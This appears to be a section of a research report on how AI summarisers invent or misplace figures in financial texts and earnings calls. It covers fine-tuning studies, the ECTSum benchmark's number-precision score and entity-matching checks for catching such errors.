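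In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY tested for this kind of confusion by having models summarize artificial financial passages full of nearly identical names and similar figures. The names could provoke mistakes like line F in the Northfield example, a kind of error that Cao and colleagues left out of their study of numbers.

Pawar and colleagues also had each model summarise the same passage ten times, on the theory that a model will contradict itself when it makes something up. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, their software classed all ten versions as having the same meaning. Either the models repeated their mistakes, or the software, which compared the texts as a whole, missed a changed name or figure. Either way, agreement between the versions did not show that a summary was right.

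### Error rates of models from 2025 and 2026

Error rates for newer models are also available on a broader task, answering questions about financial texts. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compares these models with people on accuracy and hallucination rate. Accuracy is how correctly and completely an answer states the required information, and the hallucination rate covers unsupported content of any kind, not just wrong numbers.

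| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.5% | 0.13% |
| Human baseline | 82.8% | about 2.8% |
| Mistral 3 | 81.3% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 0.08% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, at 88.4%. More accurate models did not consistently hallucinate less. Mistral 3 was nearly as accurate as the human baseline but hallucinated more than four times as often. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked thirteenth for accuracy, even though it hardly ever hallucinated. A bank that chose a summarising model by accuracy alone could therefore get one that adds a lot of unsupported material.

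## A model trained on financial text that inserts memorised amounts

In September 2026, Li and Liu reported that a small language model invented sums of money far more often after they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on financial writing. Their detector flagged an invented currency amount in 5.4% of the original model's summaries. The rate rose to 82.5% after training on financial prose, and to 90.8% after training on prose, financial questions and arithmetic.

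The models summarised short artificial texts and excerpts from annual reports, not earnings calls. Each rate is the share of summaries with at least one invented amount, so it is not comparable with Cao and colleagues' finding that 5% of individual numbers were wrong.

### The models and the test

The original model was a chat version of Mistral-7B, the small 2023 model that did badly at margins and growth rates in the previous section. Li and Liu trained two main versions of it:

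- The prose model learned from 1,000 artificial examples of summaries, lists of key points and lists of risk factors.
- The mixed model learned from 1,000 such examples, 500 questions and answers about accounting concepts, and 2,000 calculations.

The training was cheap. Each run took a few hours on a single graphics card, so a small company could easily do the same.

Each model then summarised 240 texts, 160 artificial and 80 from annual reports. Half the texts in each group contained no absolute amounts (sums of money or counts), although some of these had percentages. A faithful summary of such a text has no absolute amounts either.

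Cao and colleagues sorted errors by how a number goes wrong. Li and Liu instead used three levels of detectability:

- An overt hallucination is an invented value with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A program can find candidates by looking for currency signs.
- A covert-explicit hallucination is an invented quantity without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". A program has to extract the number and compare it with the source.
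- A covert-implicit hallucination is an unsupported claim about a quantity that gives no figure, such as "revenue increased". A program has to interpret the wording.

None of the levels covers context mismatches.

| Summaries flagged | Original | Prose | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

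The paper's abstract gives 98% for the mixed model instead of the 90.8% in the appendix (218 of 240 summaries). The 98% may be left over from earlier results on a smaller set of texts, which the appendix also mentions. The 5.4% given for the original model also differs from the appendix count of 15 summaries, or 6.3%. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding.

### The same amounts in unrelated summaries

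The mixed model wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its 240 summaries, whatever the text was about. The prose model never used that amount but inserted others. Li and Liu call this template injection. The table shows how often some of these phrases appeared in the two trained models' summaries. The original model used none of them.

| Phrase | Prose | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| "USD 1011 million" | 0% | 50% |
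| "operating cash flow of USD" | 97% | 80% |
| "USD 138 million" | 18% | 27% |
| "USD 3.3 billion" | 37% | 2% |
| "USD 1.3 billion" | 14% | 24% |

One excerpt, from an NVIDIA annual report, gave a 142% rise in data-centre revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The prose model omitted it and reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, an operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a fall in operating income. The mixed model also reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, with a cash flow of USD 1011 million and data-centre growth of 14%.

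A stock phrase is not always an error. The prose model used at least one stock phrase in all 80 of its summaries of artificial texts that contained amounts, but the detector found an invented currency amount in only 47. In the other 33, the phrase may have introduced a real figure.

Li and Liu did not trace the amounts to particular training examples. The most likely explanation is that the artificial examples were too similar. A model that sees hundreds of short summaries with a cash flow figure may learn to include one in every summary.

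The model invented amounts even when summarising texts that contained none. Poor arithmetic can't explain those errors, because there were no figures to miscalculate. A version trained only on calculations did get better at arithmetic, solving 32% of 50 problems to within 1%, while the original model solved none.

The prose model also improved at other tasks. On a five-point scale, its automatic score for listing key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9 and its score for risk factors from 3.6 to 4.4, while its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. Each task was tested on only ten texts. A developer who tested only the key points would have thought the training had worked.

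A number search would catch every invented figure in the short NVIDIA example, but in a full call transcript an invented figure is more likely to match a number by chance. Li and Liu suggest checking for amounts that recur in more than 10% of a model's summaries. This check doesn't need the source documents, but it works only if the model repeats amounts that often.

### Amount or content of the training data

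The mixed model learned from 3.5 times as many examples as the prose model, which could have caused its higher error rate. To test this, Li and Liu trained another model on 3,500 prose examples. It invented currency amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, a lower rate than that of the prose model trained on 1,000 examples. They concluded that the calculations, not the quantity of data, had made the mixed model worse.

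The control is less convincing than it looks, because the new model often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. Li and Liu found this in all 27 of its summaries of artificial texts that they inspected. The repeated sentence was usually accurate, and repeating it left little room for invented amounts. Li and Liu acknowledge that the low rate partly reflects what the model left out.

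The results for each type of text are another reason for doubt. The table gives the number of summaries in which the detector flagged a currency amount.

| Type of text | Texts | Original | Prose | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, no amounts | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Annual report, no amounts | 40 | 1 | 36 | 28 |
| Artificial, with amounts | 80 | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| Annual report, with amounts | 40 | 14 | 36 | 34 |

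The mixed model did worse than the prose model only on artificial texts with amounts. On annual reports it did somewhat better, with 62 of 80 summaries flagged, compared with 72 for the prose model. So there is no sign that the questions and calculations made the model invent more on real financial text. Li and Liu also added the questions and calculations together, so their experiment can't separate their effects.

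The difference between the original model and the two trained ones is much larger, and it appears in every row.

### How far to trust the detector

The detector flagged 14 (35%) of the original model's 40 summaries of annual-report excerpts containing amounts. Li and Liu inspected these 14 and found that the model had copied the amounts faithfully from the excerpts, but expressions such as "$5 million" had still triggered the detector. If they are right, all 14 were false alarms, and the original model's true error rate was close to zero.

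The results for texts with amounts are weaker because a flag there may mark either an invented amount or a copied one. Subtracting the original model's 14 flags from the trained models' 36 and 34 would not separate the two, since a summary can contain both.

The study's most reliable figures come from the 120 texts that contain no amounts. Any sum of money in a summary of these texts must be invented, because the model had none to copy or calculate from. The detector flagged one summary by the original model (0.8%), 116 by the prose model (96.7%) and 108 by the mixed model (90.0%).

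An appendix compares the detector with human judgement. Two people independently labelled the models' outputs for 50 of the texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.88 for currency amounts and 1 for texts without amounts. Agreement was lower for covert-explicit hallucinations (0.66) and covert-implicit ones (0.45).

Among outputs where the two people agreed about currency amounts, the detector missed one of the 88 with an invented amount and wrongly flagged seven of the 54 without one. Six of the seven false alarms were on the original model's summaries of annual-report excerpts with amounts, so at most one was on a trained model's summary. This suggests the detector overstated the original model's error rate much more than the trained models' rates. However, the sample included only 13 annual-report excerpts with amounts, and the comparison left out eight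 outputs on which the two people disagreed.

The detector was much worse at the other two levels. It missed 34 of the 73 outputs with a covert-explicit hallucination, nearly all of them summaries of texts without amounts, and 16 of the 35 with a covert-implicit one. It also flagged accurate paraphrases, such as a statement that margins "remained stable", and these accounted for most of the original model's 17.9%.

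### Why training might weaken the link to the source

Earlier research suggests a possible cause. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested how well eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, could retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text. Most did so less reliably after they were trained to be chatbots. Wang and colleagues suggest that many training examples have answers the model already knows, which teaches it to pay less attention to the text it receives. Li and Liu's examples may have had a similar effect, but neither study tested that.

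New facts in the training data can also cause errors. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples slowly, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to how many it had learned. It answered questions without a source document, so the test measured errors of memory rather than unfaithful summaries.

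*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a remedy for cases where a model needs a new skill but no new facts. Keeping some of the model's parameters fixed during training preserved its performance on the task and reduced hallucinations. This might suit a company that only wants summaries in its own style, though the method has not yet been shown to work on amounts in financial summaries.

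### Larger models and earnings calls

Larger models may lose much less from financial training. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, fine-tuned three models for the company Dragon LLM and had them answer questions about financial documents. The share of claims that the documents supported fell from 87% to 82% for the model with 12 billion parameters, stayed at 85% for the one with 32 billion, and fell from 90% to 84% for the one with 70 billion.

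Differences in training data, as well as size, may explain the milder effect. Caillaut and colleagues used about two million training examples, including 162,000 for answering from supplied documents, as well as general text meant to preserve the models' existing abilities. Li and Liu used a few thousand examples, none of which taught the model to leave out a figure when the source had none.

Caillaut and colleagues also doubt their own scores, which came from a language model acting as judge. In one example, the document gave two cash flow figures, 5,641 and 9,108, without showing which year each belonged to. The judge gave the answer "$5,641" a score of 0.20 and "$9,108" a score of 1.00, although 5,641 matched the reference answer.

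General models have memorised financial amounts too. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could give companies' annual revenues without a document. Llama 3 70B came within 10% of the right figure for 54% of companies in 2017, but only 6% in 1995. It was more likely to give the right figure for large companies, but also more likely to give a wrong one. A memorised revenue figure in a summary would be harder to spot than "USD 1011 million", because it would usually be about the right size for the company.

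A model can draw on such memories even when the prompt includes the transcript. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Unlike summarising, however, prediction calls for going beyond the transcript. Memories of individual calls also seem to be rare. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B had memorised how companies' capital spending changed after their calls, and found little sign of this in about 96% of cases.

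Li and Liu's error rates probably do not carry over to earnings calls. Their artificial texts with amounts had a median length of 38 tokens (words or parts of words), and their other texts had a median of 87, far less than a call transcript. Their firmest results are also for texts without amounts, whereas nearly every call contains them.

The habit could still matter when a call leaves out a measure. If managers discuss revenue and EPS but not cash flow, a model trained to report all three may insert a memorised cash flow figure, producing a fabricated amount like the $96 million in the Northfield example.

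## Searching the transcript for each number: the ECTSum benchmark

The simplest automated check of a summary is to search the transcript for each of the summary's numbers. In 2022 Mukherjee and colleagues used number precision, the share of these numbers found in the transcript, to compare summarising models on ECTSum, their collection of earnings calls and Reuters bullet points. The best model that reworded its source scored 91.6%, but the share of its figures that were right may be lower, because the search doesn't catch context mismatches.

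The models all predate ChatGPT, so their scores are out of date. The check works the same way on a current model's summary and has the same gaps.

### Pairing calls with Reuters bullets

Mukherjee and colleagues downloaded 7,389 transcripts from The Motley Fool, an investment website, for calls by companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. They found 3,013 Reuters articles that might match. A program paired an article with a transcript if both had the same company code and the article appeared on the day of the call or the day after. After cleaning, 2,425 pairs remained. The researchers checked 200 of them by hand and found no mismatches.

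Many of the Reuters articles also reported analysts' earnings estimates, citing the data provider Refinitiv. Mukherjee and colleagues deleted those sentences because the estimates do not come from the call. A model trained on them would have learned to add figures that were not in the transcript, much as Li and Liu's models learned to add a cash flow.

Even after the cleaning, some Reuters bullets may contain outside figures, such as a number from the earnings release that no manager mentioned on the call. The researchers allowed for such bullets when they prepared their training data. If no transcript sentence contained all of a bullet's numbers, their program chose the sentence closest in meaning. They did not publish a number precision for the Reuters bullets, so it is unclear how many of the journalists' own figures would fail the search.

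ECTSum covers only the prepared remarks, so it doesn't measure how well a model summarises the Q&A. Leaving out the Q&A also makes the search stricter. On Lyft's 2024 call, the incorrect figure of 500 basis points came up only in an analyst's question, so a search of the whole transcript would miss the error in a summary that repeated it, but a search of the remarks would catch it.

### Calculating number precision

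The formula is a simple fraction:

> number precision = numbers in the summary that also appear in the source ÷ all numbers in the summary

The seven lines of the Northfield example contain seven numbers: 96, 1.04, 4.80, 5.00, 412.6, 36 and 0.41. Four of these (1.04, 4.80, 5.00 and 412.6) appear in the transcript, so the number precision is 4/7, or 57%. All four are in incorrect lines. The only correct number, 0.41, lowers the score because the revenue appears in the transcript as $412.6 million.

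An appendix to the ECTSum paper defines the score slightly differently, as the share of numbers "consistent with the source text". Searching the transcript can't test this stricter standard. The $1.04 in line B appears in the transcript, but the line wrongly calls it adjusted EPS.

The score also takes no account of what a summary leaves out, so a summary with a single copied number scores 100%.

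### Scores of the 2022 models

The table shows number precision alongside ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words a summary shares with the Reuters text. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Number precision | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.594 | 0.327 |
| LED | 0.679 | 0.450 |
| Pegasus | 0.783 | 0.334 |
| T5 | 0.796 | 0.363 |
| LongT5 | 0.812 | 0.438 |
| BigBird | 0.844 | 0.344 |
| ECT-BPS | 0.916 | 0.467 |
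| MatchSum (extractive) | 1.000 | 0.314 |

Mukherjee and colleagues built ECT-BPS and used the other, existing models as baselines. Of the baselines, LED had the highest word overlap with the Reuters summaries, but about a third of its numbers were not in the transcript. A developer choosing among the baselines by ROUGE alone would have picked one of the least reliable models for figures.

Word overlap is a poor test of figures because a wrong amount changes only one word of a summary. *Instruction-Guided Bullet Point Summarization of Long Financial Earnings Call Transcripts* (Khatuya, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Reuters wrote "q4 ffo per share $0.41" and ECT-BPS produced the same line with "$0.45". (FFO, or funds from operations, is a profit measure that property companies use.) If each amount counts as one word, four of the five words match, so the line scores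 0.8 for overlap although its only figure is wrong.

MatchSum automatically gets perfect number precision because it copies whole sentences. Its word overlap is low partly because spoken sentences differ from Reuters's clipped style.

BART, Pegasus and T5 were at a disadvantage because they could process only 512 or 1,024 tokens at a time. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore split each transcript into pieces, had the model summarise each piece and joined the results. This could separate a figure from the heading or earlier sentence that explained it. An entailment model gave low scores to all the reworded summaries, including those by ECT-BPS.

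### Keeping the numbers away from the model

ECT-BPS combines two models, one that selects sentences and one that rewords them, and hides the numbers from the second. It has four steps:

1. **Select.** A model goes through the prepared remarks and decides whether to keep each sentence. It considers the sentence's content and position, how much it adds to those already chosen, and whether it contains a number.
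2. **Mask.** A program replaces the numbers in each chosen sentence with placeholders such as "num-one" and "num-two".
3. **Paraphrase.** A version of T5, trained on pairs of transcript sentences and Reuters bullets, rewrites the sentence in Reuters style and keeps the placeholders.
4. **Restore.** The program puts the original numbers back.

In a simplified sentence from a 2021 call by FleetCor, a payments company, "We expect Q3 adjusted net income per share of $3.35 to $3.55" becomes "We expect Q3 adjusted net income per share of $num-one to $num-two". T5 shortens this to "sees q3 adjusted earnings per share $num-one to $num-two", and the program restores the amounts.

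The placeholders stop T5 from changing digits, so it can't turn 3.55 into 3.65. But it can still swap two placeholders, such as those for this year's revenue and last year's. It can also drop the word "adjusted", or write "billion" instead of "million" if the scale word is outside the placeholder. None of these mistakes would lower number precision.

Hiding the digits may even remove a useful clue. On the same call, FleetCor's CFO raised the company's guidance for adjusted EPS to between $12.80 and $13. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), whose wording may differ slightly from ECTSum's copy, the sentence with that range does not state the period, though the sentence before it refers to the full year. A model given the amounts could infer that $12.80 is too much for one quarter, which it could not infer from "num-one".

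If T5 only copied placeholders, every number in the summary would come from the transcript and ECT-BPS would score 1. It scored 0.916, so some numbers did not come from placeholders. T5 may have learned to write numbers itself from training examples where the Reuters bullet contained a number that the matching sentence lacked, because no placeholder could stand for that number.

### A blind comparison by ten analysts

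Mukherjee and colleagues also asked ten analysts and other experts at Goldman Sachs in India to compare ECT-BPS with LED on 75 randomly chosen calls. The experts read each transcript and the two models' summaries of it, which were shown in random order without the models' names. To assess correctness, they judged whether the transcript supported each line.

| Judgement | ECT-BPS better | LED better | Equal |
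|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 45 | 18 | 12 |
| Relevance | 44 | 23 | 8 |
| Coverage | 48 | 21 | 6 |

ECT-BPS's lead in correctness is probably not due to chance. The experts were not fully independent, because four of the paper's authors worked in the same Goldman Sachs group as they did. But the experts could not see the models' names, which limits how much any loyalty could affect their ratings.

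The result broadly agrees with the models' number precision, but number precision may be a poor guide for individual calls. LED's summary was the more correct one for almost a quarter of the calls, despite its much lower average score.

### The FleetCor call, line by line

The paper includes both models' summaries of FleetCor's call for the second quarter of 2021, with an expert's verdict on each line. The table compares those verdicts with the earnings release from FLEETCOR (2021). The last column shows the result of searching Equibles's copy of the prepared remarks for each numeral exactly as written in the summary, without its dollar sign or unit.

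| Summary line, slightly shortened | Expert | Company's release | Numeral search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LED** | | | |
| Q2 revenue rose 27% to $667 million | Correct | Correct | Passes |
| Q3 adjusted EPS forecast: $12.80 to $13.90 | Wrong | $3.35 to $3.55 | Flags 13.90 |
| Quarterly adjusted net income per diluted share: $3.15 | Correct | Correct | Passes |
| Full-year EPS forecast: $12 to $13.00 | Wrong | Adjusted: $12.80 to $13.00; GAAP: $9.80 to $10.00 | Flags 13.00 |
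| 2021 revenue forecast: $2.74 billion to $2.791 billion | Correct | $2.74 billion to $2.79 billion | Flags 2.791 |
| **ECT-BPS** | | | |
| Q3 adjusted EPS forecast: $3.35 to $3.55 | Correct | Correct | Passes |
| Full-year adjusted EPS forecast: $12.80 to $13.00 | Wrong | Correct | Flags 13.00 |
| Full-year revenue forecast: $2.74 billion to $2.79 billion | Correct | Correct | Passes |
| Q2 revenue rose 27% to $667 million | Correct | Correct | Passes |
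| Q2 EPS: $2.30 | Correct | Correct | Passes |

LED's third-quarter forecast contains two errors. It gives the full-year guidance as guidance for one quarter, and it changes the top of the range from $13.00 to $13.90. The search catches the changed number but not the wrong period. If LED had copied the $13.00 correctly, the line would have passed, even though its forecast would still have been almost four times the company's actual figure for the quarter.

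The search flags LED's full-year forecast only because the correct $13.00 appears in the transcript as "$13". It misses the incorrect $12 because the CFO mentioned a "12-month" period.

The expert accepted LED's revenue forecast of $2.791 billion, although the company's figure was $2.790 billion. The difference is trivial for an investor, but the search flagged a wrong digit that the expert had missed.

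The verdict on ECT-BPS's full-year forecast is puzzling. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the model left out the word "adjusted", but their table prints the line with that word. The line is correct as printed, but without "adjusted" it would read as a GAAP forecast $3 a share above the company's own. They may have added the word to the table to show where it belonged, or they may have made a mistake. Searching the transcript for the number gives the same result with or without the word.

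Each summary contains nine numbers, not counting quarter labels and the year. The search finds six of LED's numbers in the transcript, for a number precision of 67%, and eight of ECT-BPS's, or 89%. If the program treated 13 and 13.00 as equal, the scores would rise to 78% and 100%. Because this formatting rule changes both scores by 11 percentage points, number precision is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rules.

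### Rules for a better search

A program can avoid many of these mistakes by normalising numbers (converting them to a common form) before comparing them. The table lists the main rules, each with a pair of figures it should accept as equal and a wrong figure it might let through if it is too loose.

| Rule | Should accept | May wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore commas and final zeros | "$13" for "$13.00" | Nothing new |
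| Compare units and scale words | "$2,740 million" for "$2.74 billion" | Nothing new |
| Allow rounding | "$0.41 billion" for "$412.6 million" | "$13.90" for "$14" |
| Compare ranges as a whole | "$12.80–$13.00" for "between $12.80 and $13" | A range for the wrong period |
| Recalculate derived values | A rise of $30.6 million, from $382.0 million to $412.6 million | "$13.90" as $12.90 plus 1 |

**Units and scale words.** Comparing units catches the error in line D of the Northfield example and stops LED's "$12" from matching "12-month". The check also needs to convert scale words, because a company may say "billion" on a call and print "million" in its release, as FleetCor did.

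**Rounding.** Line G passes once the program converts units and rounds. But the program should only round the transcript's number to match a less precise one in the summary, never the reverse. FleetCor's chief executive spoke of an annualised EPS of nearly $14. If the program rounds both numbers to whole dollars, LED's incorrect $13.90 matches that $14. LED's incorrect $2.791 billion also matches $2.79 billion if both can be rounded. Rounding both numbers is safer in a test like FAITH, where the program compares an answer with one known value instead of every number in a document.

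A fixed percentage allowance is even riskier. In *CHI*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) propose a score for errors in summaries that accepts any number within 5% of one in the source or the reference. For Northfield's adjusted EPS of $1.21, that would allow anything from $1.15 to $1.27. It would also accept all three of LED's incorrect amounts, since the $12 is within 5% of the $12.30 that FleetCor had forecast at the start of the year.

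Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a more careful rule, under which a program may accept an approximate number only if the text includes a word such as "about" or "roughly". The rule would allow Northfield's "about $0.41 billion" but not a bare "$1.22" for adjusted EPS.

Comparing whole ranges catches LED's "$12", which one-way rounding still accepts because the earlier forecast of $12.30 rounds to it. The summary's "$12 to $13.00" has to match a range in the transcript, and the closest one starts at $12.80, which rounds to $13, not $12.

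Line E gives a derived value, so a program has to redo the subtraction to check it. This takes little computing power. Rajpurohit and colleagues found that Python did each calculation about 540,000 times faster than Mistral-7B.

Choosing which numbers to combine is difficult. A transcript with 100 numbers has 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair has a sum, a difference and a percentage change. If a program tried every combination and ignored units, it could derive LED's $13.90 by adding FleetCor's $12.90 EPS forecast to the 1 in a "$1 billion" share buyback. It should combine only figures for the same measure, and only where a phrase such as "rose by" indicates a calculation.

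With all these rules in place, line G of the Northfield summary now passes and line D now fails. These results are more accurate, but the summary's number precision is still 57% because the two changes cancel out.

### Why the wrong basis and the wrong period still pass

Normalising the numbers doesn't help with line B (wrong basis) or line C (wrong period), because the errors are in the words.

ECT-BPS made the same kind of mistake on a real call. Reuters reported adjusted EPS from continuing operations of $0.52 for the first quarter, but Khatuya and colleagues show that the model's summary gave that figure for the third quarter. Their own model, FLAN-FinBPS, has a higher number precision of 0.939, though it also sometimes attached a correct figure to the wrong measure.

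Katwe and colleagues' method records the words that describe each number, which could help with these errors. But it uses those words only to choose between several matching numbers, so the $1.04 in line B passes because it has an exact match. Their score for quantities was also only weakly related to human ratings of individual summaries. Across 1,600 summaries of news articles, its correlation with ratings of consistency was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A high correlation was hard to achieve, because 82% of the summaries had the highest possible rating and the ratings covered more than numbers.

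Solatorio goes further by linking each number to a database record with its measure, subject, period, value and unit. The language model writes the record's identifier alongside the number, and the number gets a "verified" mark only if it agrees with that record. This resembles ECT-BPS's placeholders, except that the link remains in the text the reader sees. But the program does not check the surrounding sentence. If the model wrote "adjusted EPS" and linked the $1.04 to the record for GAAP EPS, the number would still get the mark. A reader who opened the record could see the mismatch.

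A program could also require the words to match, but companies use several names for the same measure. On FleetCor's call, the chief executive gave "cash EPS" of $3.15, while the CFO called the same figure adjusted net income per diluted share. LED used the CFO's term, and Reuters would normally write "adjusted earnings per share". Requiring identical words would raise false alarms here, but a looser comparison might treat basic and adjusted EPS as the same.

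### Newer language models on ECTSum

Researchers still use ECTSum, but several later tests with larger language models leave out number precision. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models in Finance (FinLLMs)* (2024), GPT-4 scored 30% on ROUGE-1 without seeing any examples, compared with 47% for the specialised model. The gap probably reflects GPT-4's style more than its accuracy, because it had no Reuters bullets to imitate.

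In *FinAudio*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarise 64 ECTSum calls from machine-made transcripts of the recordings. The summaries' word overlap with those from Reuters was very low, at 0.05 to 0.07 on ROUGE-L, a related measure on which ECT-BPS had scored 0.51. *FinAudio* does not report how many of the numbers in GPT-4o's summaries were in the transcripts.

Other work uses ECTSum to test sentence selection. The FinLLM Leaderboard presents it as an extractive task and scores summaries by their similarity to the reference. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) prompts a language model to rate the importance of each sentence in a transcript. A system that only copies sentences has perfect number precision, so neither use shows whether a current model would change a figure when rewording a sentence.

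If someone did measure number precision for a current model, a low score could be misleading, because many of the numbers missing from the source might be correct roundings or calculations, as in the Claude summaries of annual reports. A model that works out growth rates could score lower than one that copies every figure but puts some under the wrong heading.

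## Matching names, dates and amounts: a 2026 study of earnings calls

A number search does not check names, so it can't show whether a summary credits a takeover to the right company. In a broader check, software picks out the names, dates and amounts in a summary and looks for each one in the transcript. *Enhancing Business Analytics through Hybrid Summarization of Financial Reports* (Rehman, 2026) applied this check to four small models trained on ECTSum's earnings calls. In summaries from BART-base, the smallest of the four, 74% of the names, dates and amounts were in the transcript.

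The other 26% were probably not all errors, because the models imitated Reuters's clipped style and a search for "q2" does not find "second quarter". Some of the 74% may have been context mismatches, and therefore wrong.

### The four models

Rehman had little computing power and trained the models on a single graphics card. BART-base, BART-large and PEGASUS-large received at most 1,024 tokens per call, much less than a typical set of prepared remarks. Rehman therefore used a program called LexRank to select up to 15 central sentences from each call, which the models then reworded. Rehman calls this combination a hybrid. The fourth model, LED, received up to 4,096 tokens of the remarks directly.

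Unlike Mukherjee and colleagues' system, ECT-BPS, Rehman's models were given the numbers and could change them. Their summaries were also less similar to the Reuters bullets. Of Rehman's models, LED had the highest word overlap, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.37, compared with 0.47 for ECT-BPS. Rehman attributes the gap to limited computing power, shorter inputs and less training, so the entity scores may also understate what these models can do.

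### Recognising entities and scoring them

Named-entity recognition finds names and similar expressions in a text and labels each with a type. In "Northfield bought Halden in the second quarter", a recogniser should label Northfield and Halden as organisations and "the second quarter" as a date. The recogniser is usually a trained model too, and it makes mistakes. If it misses a company's name, the check won't search the transcript for that name.

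Rehman does not name the recogniser or list the types of entity it counted. Most were probably dates and amounts, because Reuters bullets contain few other names. ECTSum's copies of the bullets often replace the company's name with the placeholder "compname", and the models learned to write "compname" too. The study is therefore a weak test of whether a model names the right company.

The scores come from Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, who developed them at Amazon for summaries of news articles. One score compares the summary with its source:

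> entity precision = entities in the summary that also appear in the transcript ÷ all entities in the summary

The other three compare it with the reference, here the Reuters bullets:

> reference precision = entities in both the summary and the reference ÷ all entities in the summary
>
> reference recall = entities in both the summary and the reference ÷ all entities in the reference
>
> F1 = 2 × reference precision × reference recall ÷ (reference precision + reference recall)

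F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Suppose that a model and a journalist summarise the Northfield call as follows:

The model's and the journalist's summaries both give Northfield's Q2 revenue as $412.6 million. The model's summary lists adjusted EPS as $1.04 and Brandt as the buyer of Halden, while the journalist's lists adjusted EPS as $1.21 and Northfield as the buyer.

The model's summary has six entities.

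| Entity in the model's summary | In the transcript | In the journalist's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield | Yes | Yes |
| Q2 | No ("second-quarter") | Yes |
| $412.6 million | Yes | Yes |
| $1.04 | Yes | No |
| Brandt | Yes | No |
| Halden | Yes | Yes |

Entity precision is 5/6, or 83%. Reference precision is 4/6, or 67%. The model included four of the five entities in the journalist's summary, so reference recall is 80% and F1 is 73%.

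The search of the transcript flags only "Q2", which is correct in the summary. The comparison with the journalist's text does better here because it flags $1.04 and Brandt, the two entities that the model misused. But it would also flag any correct figure that the journalist had left out, and it can't check a summary produced before any journalist has written about the call.

### Results on 495 calls

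Rehman calculated each score in two ways, counting either every mention of an entity or each different entity once. The table gives the results in percent.

| Score | BART-base | BART-large | PEGASUS-large | LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every mention** | | | | |
| Entity precision | 74.0 | 75.5 | 72.4 | 80.9 |
| Reference precision | 60.9 | 58.7 | 67.8 | 53.7 |
| Reference recall | 31.7 | 42.0 | 66.1 | 49.1 |
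| F1 | 35.1 | 41.0 | 56.1 | 42.5 |
| **Each entity once** | | | | |
| Entity precision | 71.4 | 72.4 | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| Reference precision | 58.2 | 55.3 | 62.9 | 50.6 |
| Reference recall | 34.7 | 42.8 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| F1 | 37.4 | 41.3 | 45.0 | 42.7 |

LED had the highest entity precision but the lowest reference precision. Its summaries could be up to 512 tokens long, four times the limit for the other models, and may have included more details that Reuters left out. According to the paper's abstract, the hybrid method improves factual consistency. It did improve PEGASUS's agreement with Reuters, but all three hybrid models matched the transcript less closely than LED did.

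The F1 scores are lower than those calculated from the precision and recall in the table. For BART-base, a precision of 60.9% and a recall of 31.7% would give an F1 of about 42%, not 35%. Rehman probably calculated F1 for each summary and then averaged the results, which usually gives a lower number.

PEGASUS's recall falls from 66% to 42% when each entity counts only once, probably because its summaries repeat entities. For example, Reuters reported EPS of $2.88 and adjusted EPS of $2.94 for the oil company Phillips 66 in the fourth quarter of 2021, but PEGASUS's summary of that quarter's call gave $2.94 twice and omitted $2.88. Counting both mentions as matches and dividing by Reuters's two amounts would give a recall of 100% for amounts, while counting each amount once would give 50%.

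Entity precision can miss a figure given for the wrong period, as LED's summary of the same call shows. The model first gave adjusted EPS for the quarter correctly as $2.94, then gave it as $5.70, which was the figure for the full year. If a manager mentioned $5.70 on the call, this error raises LED's entity precision. LED also put the quarter's adjusted pre-tax income at $3.1 billion, when pre-tax income was $668 million.

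A program could have found the EPS error without the transcript, because the summary gives two values for the same measure in the same quarter. It would only have to recognise that "q4" and "fourth quarter 2021" are the same period.

These results also conflict with the number precision that Mukherjee and colleagues measured on the same collection. They found 78% of the numbers in PEGASUS's summaries in the transcripts, compared with 68% for LED, while in Rehman's study LED did better than PEGASUS. The two studies trained the models differently and counted different things, so neither ranking reliably shows which model is better.

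### What a missing entity means

BART-base's one-line summary of the Phillips 66 call was "q4 adjusted earnings per share $2.94", which Rehman judged correct. But if the recogniser labels "q4" as a date and the managers only said "fourth quarter", the summary's entity precision is 50%, because only "$2.94" matches the call.

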